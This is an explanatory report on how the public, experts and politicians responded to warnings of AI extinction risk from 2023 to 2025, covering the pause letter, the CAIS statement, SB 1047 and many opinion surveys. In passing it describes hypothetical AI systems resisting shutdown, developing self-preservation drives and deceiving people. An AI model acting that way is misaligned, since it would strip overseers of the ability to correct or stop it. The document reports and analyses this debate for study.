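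On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model than its predecessors. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable by outsiders, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not quickly agree to pause. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, while other AI research continued.

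The signatories gave several reasons. They asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, take over even fulfilling jobs, or "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and they objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. Its references include Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the paper on the harms of language models that led to Timnit Gebru's dispute with Google. Gebru and her co-authors still rejected the letter because they thought it ignored the harm companies were already doing.

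Fortune (2023) began its story with Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who were among the first 1,100 or so people to sign. The heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, also signed, but no executive of a leading laboratory did. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), reports soon followed that Musk was backing a competitor to ChatGPT, which made it easier to doubt his motives.

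The letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures, but the laboratories did not pause. Max Tegmark, who organised it, told The Guardian six months later that he had never expected them to. He said that many executives had privately wanted a pause, but that "no company can pause alone".

### Hinton, the one-sentence statement and Bletchley

In May the warning came from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most respected researchers in the field. Hinton, then 75, had helped develop the methods behind modern neural networks and had worked at Google since 2013, when it bought his company for $44 million. Fortune (2023) reported that he left to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and that he regretted his life's work because "bad actors" might misuse it. He consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work otherwise.

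Hinton also feared that people would lose control of AI. In remarks published by MIT's Sloan business school, he said a digital intelligence can outlive its hardware because another machine can run the same instructions. He thought it might keep people around for a while to run the power stations, "but after that, maybe not". He admitted he had no simple solution.

Hinton's departure from Google came close to the resignations "in conscience" that Kasperson and colleagues had expected to alarm the public, although he praised the company as a "proper steward" of the technology. It also weakened an objection critics could make in 2014 and 2015, that the loudest warnings came from a physicist and the head of a car company.

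On 30 May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. The signatories called for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, along with dangers "such as pandemics and nuclear war". CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. No leader of Meta, Facebook's parent company, had signed.

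Heaven's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* quotes Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, on the statement's wording. Hendrycks avoided "existential risk" because people read different things into it, as with a Rorschach test, and he didn't want anyone to think the statement was about damage to the economy. The signatories were clear about the danger but vague about what to do. Executives who would never have agreed to stop training their models could sign the statement because it committed them to nothing.

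CAIS was less careful with its press release, which put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had listed AI alongside nuclear war but had not said the two risks were equally large. Many members of the public later objected to this comparison.

On 7 June, eight days after the statement came out, Britain announced an international summit on AI safety. It took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration there. According to the UK government, they agreed that substantial risks might come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control", and that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic".

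The declaration did not mention extinction and was not binding. Still, the White House had set such long-term concerns aside in 2016, and seven years later governments that agreed on little else endorsed a warning about losing control of AI.

### The case against the warning

*Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports a June poll of 119 chief executives at a Yale conference. Of these, 8% said AI could destroy humanity within five years, 34% said within ten, and 58% said it could never happen. The shares add up to 100%, so the poll probably offered no answer for executives who thought it could happen later, such as in 2060.

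That same week Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, called the idea that AI posed a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". He had no doubt that machines would outsmart people, though not for many years, but he considered the fear of a takeover "a projection of human nature on machines". He argued that an AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that people would not build a system they realised was unsafe. He compared asking how to make human-level AI safe with asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable.

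The turbojet comparison is better than Andrew Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars, because turbojets were built and became safe. But engineers made them safe partly by studying engines that had failed, and no engine failure could have killed everyone. LeCun's off switch works only if people notice the danger in time and the system has not found a way to stop them from using it. Those who fear loss of control argue that a system would resist being switched off because staying on helps it achieve its aims, not because it shares human nature, so the dispute depends on whether trained systems have lasting aims. LeCun's confidence that people would not build an unsafe system is also hard to reconcile with Tegmark's account of executives who wanted to pause but felt they couldn't.

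Meredith Whittaker, the president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, complained instead that Hinton had not shown up when Gebru and others risked their careers to raise concerns. She made the complaint in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, where she called his interviews a "redemption tour". Whittaker had organised Google employees against a military contract and says the company forced her out in 2019, which Google disputes.

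Hinton had told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker answered that AI was already harming Black people, women, disabled people and people in insecure jobs, and that these harms were existential for them. She saw no evidence that language models had "the spark of consciousness". She thought talk of a takeover distracted people from the "handful of corporations" that decide what AI does and whom it serves. She told Heaven that "ghost stories are contagious" and that there was no more evidence for existential risk than there had been in 1950.

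Whittaker had good reason to say that people listened to Hinton more readily than to the women who had spoken up earlier, but this does not show that Hinton was wrong. Her point about consciousness doesn't refute the argument either, because the argument does not require a conscious machine. Her comparison with 1950 was an exaggeration. No machine had come close to taking control of anything by 2023, but some could write working code, which was some evidence that more capable ones might follow. Her point about power was stronger, because if a few companies decide how the world uses AI, their conduct matters whether one fears discrimination or extinction. The pause letter had made much the same point about unelected tech leaders.

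Other critics thought the warning was a waste of time or a sales pitch. Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, called it "an absurd use of our time". Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society thought it implied that AI had not yet done any serious harm. At The Washington Post's *The Futurist Summit* (2023), Whittaker described ChatGPT as "a very expensive advertisement". The Los Angeles Times quoted its columnist Brian Merchant, who had argued that doomsday talk served the marketing strategy of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It also quoted the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, who suspected that such talk was linked to executives' calls for regulation. Facebook, for example, had asked for rules and was then included when legislators wrote them.

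The suspicion is reasonable in Altman's case, since he had asked senators for regulation two weeks before he signed. It is much less reasonable for Hinton, who left his job to speak, or Russell, who had given the same warning before OpenAI existed. Opponents of regulation could have commercial motives too. LeCun argued against regulation that would keep AI research "under lock and key", and his employer stood to gain if he won the argument.

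### Most agreed and few worried

Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults in April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter, and another 2,407 on 2 and 3 June, just after the CAIS statement. Both samples came from Prolific, an online panel of paid volunteers. Researchers modelled how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and place, then weighted each group by its share of the adult population.

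| Question | Month | Estimated answers of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Pause some kinds of AI research? | April | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| Should a federal agency regulate AI, as one does for medicines? | April | 70% yes, 21% no |
| Will AI do more good or more harm? | April | 48% good, 31% harm |
| Will AI become more intelligent than people? | April | 67% at least moderately likely |
| Will AI cause human extinction within 10 years? | April | 9% at least moderately likely |
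| Will AI cause human extinction within 50 years? | April | 22% at least moderately likely |
| What is the likeliest cause of human extinction? | April | 4% AI, 42% nuclear war |
| Agree with the CAIS statement? | June | 59% agree, 26% disagree |
| Worry about AI's negative effects in daily life? | April | 72% little or not at all |
| The same question | June | 68% little or not at all |

Most people accepted the first step of the argument, that machines would probably surpass them. Far fewer expected this to end in extinction, even within 50 years.

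Support for a pause held up under different wordings. YouGov found between 58% and 61% in favour. Rethink Priorities found less support, and thought its more neutral wording might be the reason. Its question said that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed. But YouGov also mentioned opposition to the letter in one version of its question and still found 60% support, so the difference may come from the samples. Women supported a pause more than men did, although they were more doubtful that AI would outsmart people. Democrats supported a federal regulator more than Republicans did, but the parties did not differ on the pause.

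Agreement with the CAIS statement varied widely among the groups Kestin and Soares compare, all of which saw the same sentence. In July 2023, 70% of voters agreed in a poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, as did 93% of people who had chosen to attend a lecture on AI and extinction in 2026. The students' age may partly explain the low figure at Harvard. In the June survey, people aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree with the statement, though a majority of them supported it.

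People's estimates of the extinction risk depended on how the question was asked. Rethink Priorities reports that about 66% of respondents called extinction from AI "not at all likely" in April. When it asked in June for a percentage chance by 2100, only about 13% gave zero. The average was 26%, although the most common answer was around 1%. The later deadline may explain part of the difference, but so many people are unlikely to have changed their minds in six weeks. Many probably had no settled view and gave whatever answer the scale made easy.

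Hinton's departure and the CAIS statement both fell between the two surveys, so the question on daily worry gives a rough test of their effect. The share who worried little or not at all fell by only four points. A randomly chosen person from the June survey had a 52% chance of worrying more than one from the earlier survey, where 50% would mean no change. A month of front-page warnings from the field's leading scientists had barely changed how much people worried day to day, though the June survey came only days after the statement, too early to catch a slow effect.

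Someone can agree that extinction deserves attention and still not worry about it, just as people want strict rules for aircraft without thinking about crashes every day. Rethink Priorities did not ask how much people worried about anything else, so 72% might be normal for a distant danger. Worry was correlated more strongly with the belief that AI would do more harm than good than with the belief that it would cause extinction. The researchers suggest that people find losing a job easier to picture than the end of humanity. People may also think more about losing a job because they feel they can do something about it.

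The gap between belief and concern has lasted. In a poll of 3,008 American voters from around the start of June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

### Why people disagreed with the statement

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* asked 1,101 new respondents from the same panel whether they agreed with the statement and why. Researchers sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into categories, and an explanation could fall into more than one. The figures are not weighted to match the population.

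| Reason | Share of those who disagreed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | "It's not nuclear war bad" |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown" |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | "It is unlikely to happen anytime soon" |
| People will control it | 8.8% | "AI will always rely on humans" |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | "I think AI technology should be embraced" |
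| AI is not capable of harm | 5% | "I don't think that AI can have consciousness" |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" |

Many people in the largest group objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. One thought AI was worth considering but not "to that extreme". The 26% who disagreed in the June survey probably included some people who rejected only the comparison and may well support rules for AI. Others brought up climate change, which the statement had left out. Among those below the median age, 43.3% mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of older people.

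Whittaker and Burrell had argued that the harm AI companies were already doing deserved attention first, while the examples in this group are mostly about war, disease and the climate. One person who rejected the idea of extinction did fear that governments would use AI against their own people.

Many of the respondents who said "not yet" seemed to think it obvious that the danger needed no attention in 2023 because AI did not pose it yet. That follows only if AI will not become dangerous soon, or if people will have time to react when it does. One respondent gave as a reason that they had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and 39 years later it had not happened. Another could not get Siri to take dictation reliably, so direct use of AI had evidently given people reasons for doubt as well as alarm. Failed predictions are fair evidence, though mostly about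 timing. The complaint about Siri resembles the reasoning of people on flood plains who prepare only for the floods they remember.

Several answers about control are based on a mistake. One person wrote that AI "will only do as programed", but developers do not program a trained system's aims. Another admitted to not understanding AI very well and asked why nobody could just shut down a dangerous computer. LeCun, a leading AI researcher, had said much the same about the off switch. Experts and laypeople can reach the same sceptical conclusion for very different reasons, so the conclusion alone does not show whether someone is confused.

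People who thought AI could not cause harm often cited its lack of feelings or consciousness, much as Whittaker had. Very few mentioned science fiction, although Joy and others had long blamed it for the public's disbelief. None of the categories covers distrust of the signatories, the objection the press had focused on.

These absences are weak evidence, because people do not always know why they hold an opinion. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judging four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the far right, yet none gave its position as a reason. Someone who dislikes Musk, or has always found robots silly, may likewise dismiss the CAIS statement at once, search for a respectable reason when asked for one in the next question, and write "climate change". That reason would be a rationalisation, even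 if the person sincerely believed it.

A person's stated reason for disagreeing can also be real but not decisive. Someone may think that AI is far off, that people will control it and that nuclear war is worse, but write down only the first reason that comes to mind. Answering that objection would leave the other two. To find out which reasons matter, researchers would have to address one at a time, for example by dropping nuclear war from the statement or explaining why an off switch might fail, and see whether agreement rises.

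The same doubts apply to people who agreed. The researchers did not sort these people's answers, many of which only repeated that AI was risky. Some may have weighed the argument, while others may have agreed because a famous person did or because they generally disliked computers.

### Who thinks of AI without a prompt

In all these surveys, the pollster brought up AI and extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of the subject, instead asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction in the next 100 years, from most to least probable. It counts people as aware of the risk if they name AI, robots or computers, but not if they write only "technology". The share counted as aware was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*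 adds a result from 2026.

The group surveyed only about 300 people each time, again through Prolific. Even with a perfectly random sample of that size, the 24% could easily be five points too high or too low. The increase from 7% to 12%, over the months that included ChatGPT's first success and the pause letter, is barely larger than chance would readily produce. The increase from 12% to 15% could be due to chance, although Hinton's departure, the CAIS statement and Bletchley all fell within that year. The rise to 24% by the end of 2025 is less likely to be due to chance. Like the question on daily worry, this series gives little sign that the expert warnings of 2023 had a large immediate effect on what people thought about unprompted.

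In its write-up, the Observatory calls the method rough and says the 24% is not very meaningful by itself. Some respondents did not take the questions seriously or contradicted themselves. Readers also objected to the word "awareness", because someone may know the argument well and still think three other disasters are more likely. The reply was that few people have three other serious fears of extinction.

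British results cast doubt on that reply. In the summer of 2024 Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to end humanity in the next 100 years. A language model sorted the answers, and researchers checked its work. Of the respondents, 58% named climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 25% asteroids or other cosmic events. Only 9% named AI, about as many as named natural disasters. But nearly everyone filled all three spaces, so someone who had heard the argument about AI and found it fairly plausible could easily have left it out because they listed three other threats.

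In 2023, 17% of Britons picked AI or robots from YouGov's list, almost twice the share who named them unprompted. Climate change was chosen by 38% of people with a list but named by 58% without one. This is partly because people who wrote their own answers usually gave three, while those with a list seem to have picked about two. The extra answers should have raised the unprompted figure for AI too, which makes the lower figure more striking.

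Rethink Priorities offers two explanations. People may not think of AI until someone mentions it, and then find the threat plausible. Or they may think of it but keep quiet for fear of looking silly, which is no longer a worry when a pollster lists AI as an option. The American survey of April 2023 provides slight evidence for the second explanation. It asked people to guess how many others thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, but only 9% said they thought so themselves. Some people may have been hiding a belief they suspected others held, but they may just as well have overestimated how many others held it. If embarrassment did keep people quiet, a question that leaves them to name AI themselves would understate how many had taken the warning seriously.

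## 2024–2025: organised opposition and the gap between experts and the public

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced a bill that would have placed substantial requirements on the AI companies whose heads had signed the 2023 extinction statement. The statement itself had required nothing of them. Investors, start-ups and politicians who had been able to ignore its warning now stood to lose or gain from it, and an organised opposition soon formed.

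### California's SB 1047

Senate Bill 1047 covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, which only a few companies could afford. It would have required their developers to run safety tests, according to Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) adds that developers would have had to give the state attorney general their safety plans and be able to turn off any model they directly controlled. If a model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, the attorney general could have held its developer liable. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, helped draft the bill. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the required safeguards mostly consisted of having a safety policy, telling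 the state what it was and following it.

Yann LeCun opposed SB 1047, which would have required companies to have an off switch for their AI. He had earlier cited the off switch as a reason not to worry about AI.

Technology lobbyists usually kept their complaints about California's AI bills inside the state capitol, but KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that they fought SB 1047 with open letters. Chamber of Progress, an industry group, warned in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that companies would leave and the state would lose their tax revenue. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco, also opposed the bill, as did many start-ups and investors. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and a large service workers' union supported it.

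The most serious objection concerned open-source AI, meaning models published for anyone to run and alter. Developers can't supervise what strangers do with a published model, and they may stop publishing if they might have to pay for the damage those strangers cause. That would hurt start-ups and university researchers who depend on free models, even though the bill didn't cover them directly.

Opponents also objected to things the bill did not contain. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists their errors about how confident developers had to be that a model was safe, what counted as perjury, which models needed an off switch and which developers the bill covered.

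### The same bill in three polls

The pro-regulation AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polled Californians on SB 1047 and found 59% support in July 2024 (*SB 1047 Survey*) and 65% in early August (*Poll*). Within days, a survey by the polling firm Bold Decision found 28% in support and 46% opposed (Rosenblatt, 2024, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*).

Wiener called Bold Decision's question the most "manipulative push poll question" he had ever seen, according to The American Prospect. A push poll tries to change opinions while pretending to measure them. In September AIPI's director wrote a new question with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of regulating AI. AIPI published the result in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

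| Poll in 2024 | What the question told voters | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | Companies must run safety tests and answer for catastrophic harm. AI may help with cyber attacks and biological weapons. Critics fear for small and open-source developers. | 59% | 20% |
| Bold Decision, August | A new agency will decide how companies may develop AI. Small start-ups may pay tens of millions in fines for ignoring "state bureaucrats". Jobs may leave California. | 28% | 46% |
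| AIPI with Ball, September | Large developers face safety protocols, audits, a state board and lawsuits. Each side's main arguments follow. | 62% | 25% |

Bold Decision's question left out the bill's purpose and followed one that credited AI with up to 11 million new jobs in California. AIPI's July question was fairer but focused on weapons. The September poll is the best of the three because an opponent of the bill had agreed to the wording. It supports AIPI's claim that most voters who heard a fair description liked the bill.

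But their support was soft. When pollsters asked the same 1,018 voters which side's arguments they agreed with, 54% chose the supporters, but 48% did after hearing who was on each side. The change came mainly from Democrats, whose agreement fell from 61% to 50%, while Republicans' went from 46% to 47%. Democrats had just learned that Pelosi opposed the bill and that Musk, who had endorsed Donald Trump that summer, supported it. They seem to have taken cues from these prominent figures, though the summaries of the arguments also changed between the two questions.

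### The veto and the parties

Gavin Newsom, the governor, vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, but he objected that the bill judged models by their cost and size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to a large model even when someone used it for the most basic tasks. He wanted rules based on where people deploy AI and on "empirical evidence and science".

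Judging an AI system by where it is deployed is sensible for software that approves loans, but works less well for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because that model is dangerous wherever it runs. Newsom's demand for evidence was also hard to meet, because there is no data on a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The evidence has to come from testing the most capable models, which SB 1047 would have required companies to do. His point about small models was better, but it was an argument for a broader law. Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

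A governor could also veto the bill with little political risk. AIPI itself conceded that voters cared less about AI than about other issues, and people who support a bill only when a pollster describes it to them are unlikely to vote against a governor for vetoing it.

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and the next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. In August investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a campaign fund with more than $100 million to spend against politicians who wanted strict rules. But Republicans did not all support the industry. In July the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI.

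Dan Kahan's experiment on nanotechnology suggested that opinion could split once a new technology acquired a cultural meaning. The prominent people in the AI dispute were too politically mixed for that to happen quickly. In the September poll, 68% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans supported SB 1047 before they heard who was for or against it.

### Hype, regulatory capture and normal technology

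In 2024 and 2025, critics of the warnings made three arguments, each of which gave politicians a reason to leave AI companies unregulated or to regulate something else.

Some critics repeated the charge from 2023 that talk of extinction is advertising because it makes the product sound very powerful. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) made a scholarly version of this argument. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims", along with dramatic language that attracts attention much as hype does. Many of the papers made the danger depend on machines becoming conscious, and one expected AI to develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. Few discussed who owns the computers or what institutions would do in the meantime.

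These are real weaknesses, but mostly not in the four-step argument, which doesn't depend on AI being conscious. Bareis and colleagues searched only two databases of indexed publications, although they note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, so their sample missed much of the best work and much of the worst. They also credit the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, though he spent 2023 attacking the idea. Companies may well enjoy sounding powerful, but treating their warnings as advertising can't explain why the industry lobbied so hard against a bill that took those warnings seriously.

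That lobbying is also relevant to the charge of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. Safety tests and lawyers cost about the same for a large company as for a small one, so a large company can absorb an expense that its smaller rivals struggle to meet. On this view the warnings, sincere or not, help the largest laboratories. Andreessen borrowed an old comparison with Prohibition, when Baptists campaigned against alcohol on principle and bootleggers profited from the ban.

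There is little sign that the largest firms were behind SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic lobbied to weaken it, then said that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed the costs. The $100 million threshold exempted nearly every start-up. A law can still protect big companies that fought it, though, and the worry about open-source models did not depend on anybody's motives. A better reply is that the risk of regulatory capture is a reason to write a law carefully, with thresholds and independent inspectors, but doesn't show whether the danger is real. In the September poll, 54% of voters worried more about malicious users of AI, and 31% worried more about power concentrating in large technology companies.

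The strongest of the three criticisms came from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They called AI "normal" because they expected it to be important in the way that electricity and the internet were. They distinguished between inventing a method, building products with it, and adopting those products, which is slow. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expected hospitals, courts and banks to adopt AI at a similar pace, for good reasons such as liability and safety rules, and thought the delay would give people time to notice faults.

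Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguished intelligence from power, arguing that a clever system can do great harm only if somebody gives it access to money, machinery or networks. Engineers can limit that access in many ways that don't depend on the system having good aims, such as restricting its permissions, monitoring it and building in circuit breakers, as they do for other unreliable components. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore rejected the fourth step of the argument more than the first. They preferred policies that make society resilient to many kinds of failure, and feared that keeping AI in a few hands would create the concentrated power that makes failure catastrophic.

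Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expected very fast progress, replied that adoption was already quick because doctors, lawyers and programmers had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. Speed matters most at AI companies, which are also the least cautious adopters and can set their own models to work on building better ones without outside approval. Restricting a system's permissions works only while its owners keep the restrictions in place, and competition pushes owners to relax them.

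In November 2025 the two groups published a joint essay on their points of agreement. They accepted that AI could remain a normal technology until someone builds systems that match people at nearly everything, and that such systems would not be normal if they arrived and spread in the near future. This greatly narrowed the dispute, which was now mostly about when such systems would come and how quickly people would hand them control. Both sides supported more transparency from companies in the meantime.

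### What experts and the public worry about

In the summer and autumn of 2024, Pew Research Center surveyed both people who build AI and the general public. The results below come from *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025).

| Answer | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
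| AI is more likely to harm than benefit me | 43% | 15% |
| Highly worried about lost jobs | 56% | 25% |
| Highly worried about lost human connection | 57% | 37% |
| Highly worried about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Highly worried about bias | 55% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate it | 62% | 53% |

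The gap is widest on AI in general, personal benefit and jobs, and experts tend to have secure, well-paid jobs themselves. The gap disappears on bias and false information. Experts also rated AI's abilities more highly. About half thought it would drive people better than human drivers do, compared with 19% of the public. Americans were therefore more worried about AI than experts were, even though they thought it less capable, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the argument about superintelligence had persuaded them.

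Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in the private sector.

In Germany, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) did ask about catastrophe in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They compared the answers of the 1,100 members of the public described earlier with those of 119 academics who worked on AI and rated scenarios from the same list. The scores for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value run from −100 to 100.

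| In ten years, AI ... | Likelihood, public | Likelihood, experts | Risk, public | Risk, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | 42 | 31 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | −24 | 57 | 44 |
| is more intelligent than humans | 18 | −6 | 49 | 16 |
| destroys many jobs | 46 | 57 | 49 | 46 |
| supervises our private life | 56 | 61 | 67 | 65 |

The public thought the destruction of humanity was much more likely than the experts did, but still unlikely. It expected people to lose control of AI within ten years, but did not expect this to kill everyone. Many people must have taken losing control to mean something milder than the argument's fourth step, such as software that nobody can correct or companies that nobody can restrain.

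The risk scores are stranger, because both groups rated AI supervising their private life as a higher personal risk than AI destroying humanity, which would presumably kill them too. People may have given extinction a lower score because they didn't believe it would happen, although a separate question covered likelihood. Or they may have been reporting how strongly each phrase made them feel, and surveillance is easier to imagine. The expert figures are rough, because only about 25 experts can have rated any one scenario.

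Brauner and colleagues then used regression, which finds the formula that best predicts one score from others, to see how people weigh risk against benefit:

- Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit
- Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

In judging AI overall, experts gave a point of benefit about three times as much weight as a point of risk, while the public gave it about twice as much. Brauner and colleagues treat this as an important second difference between the groups, in addition to the different risks and benefits they see, but it explains almost none of the gap in overall attitudes. The public's average scores were 34.7 for risk and −5.2 for benefit, and putting these into either group's formula gives an overall attitude of about −20. The experts' average attitude was −4. They liked AI better because they saw more benefit and less risk in it, and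 would apparently have disliked it as much as the public did if they had seen the same risks and benefits.

The public seems to rely more than experts on the affect heuristic, judging both risks and benefits by a single feeling. The correlation between a person's average risk and benefit scores was −0.64 for the public and −0.30 for experts, who found it easier to call something both useful and dangerous.

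A smaller study suggests that these attitudes vary between countries. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 60 people from China and 52 from Germany to rate the same scenarios. Chinese participants rated AI's value at 20 on average, and German participants at −12. Chinese participants saw less risk but gave it nearly as much weight as benefit, while German participants gave benefit about twice as much weight as risk.

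The researchers recruited the participants through friends and colleagues, and most were young and well educated. The Germans in this sample rated the likelihood of humanity's destruction at −54, 34 points lower than the German public did in the larger study. Two groups of Germans differed that much, so the comparison between countries isn't very reliable.

### Why experts disagree with one another

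Experts disagree too much about AI risk to be treated as a single group. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports Severin Field's survey of 111 experts, mostly academics, about a tenth of those he emailed. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Their answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off, thought the risks were overstated and wanted human-level systems soon. Others expected advanced systems to develop their own drives, including self-preservation, and wanted more caution.

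Most respondents (77%) said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 43% said that people generally overstate those risks, and 42% thought AI scientists that outperform humans were too far away to worry about. A researcher can consistently think a danger is exaggerated and still want colleagues to work on it.

Field attributes the disagreement to unfamiliarity with safety concepts. 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, Bostrom's term for the idea behind the argument's third step, and only 21% knew it fairly well or better. Respondents who knew such terms were less likely to agree that we can always turn AI off. 15% agreed among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, compared with 41% of the rest.

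However, people who already fear AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so worry may lead to familiarity. Field also recruited most of his safety researchers from the fellowship that funded his survey. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had only a weak correlation (−0.23) with thinking the risks overstated, and accounted for about 5% of the variation.

Field ran a small experiment that tests his explanation better. He gave each participant one of four texts at random: a passage by Stuart Russell on alignment, an excerpt from Bill Joy's essay of 2000, a dramatic forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary news story about AI that mentioned no catastrophe. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. If experts were sceptical simply because they hadn't heard the argument, reading Russell should have changed some of their opinions. But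 a few minutes' reading teaches people little, and only 87 participants got past this stage of the survey, too few to detect a modest effect.

In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the Americans who knew most about what AI can do were also the most likely to consider the risks a good reason not to develop expert-level or superhuman AI. But the survey's quiz included whether AI can deceive people and take action to avoid being shut down. People who scored well on it had learned about AI's dangers in particular, whereas the experts Pew surveyed mostly knew how to build AI. These results don't support either side's assumption that people would agree with it if they knew more.

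### A book and a call for prohibition

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It made the best-seller lists and gave the public the argument in its most extreme form. Yudkowsky and Soares stressed the second step of the argument, that an AI will end up with strange wants because companies grow it through training and don't choose them. As an analogy, they wrote that evolution "trained" humans to seek energy-rich food, but humans went on to invent sweeteners with no energy in them. They called for an international treaty to halt the development of more capable AI, enforced if necessary by destroying data centres.

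Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the actor Stephen Fry praised the book, but many reviewers did not. *New Scientist* called its arguments superficially appealing but fatally flawed. In *The Atlantic*, Adam Becker revived the charge of hype and described people who give such warnings as useful idiots for the industry they oppose. The philosopher William MacAskill, who also takes the danger seriously, objected to the book's comparison with evolution because developers can examine, test and retrain a system many times, which evolution could not do with us. He also thought the book relied too heavily on a sudden leap in ability that would leave developers no time to do this.

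MacAskill's criticism is the most useful because it concerns the certainty in the book's title. Saying that everyone dies means putting every step of the argument near 100%, but the median AI researcher in surveys from 2016 to 2023 gave an outcome that bad about a 5% chance. A reader could find the book much too confident and still think 5% is high enough to justify a treaty. Reviews can't show how many readers reacted that way. Researchers took up that question in 2026 with a Harvard audience at a talk on the book.

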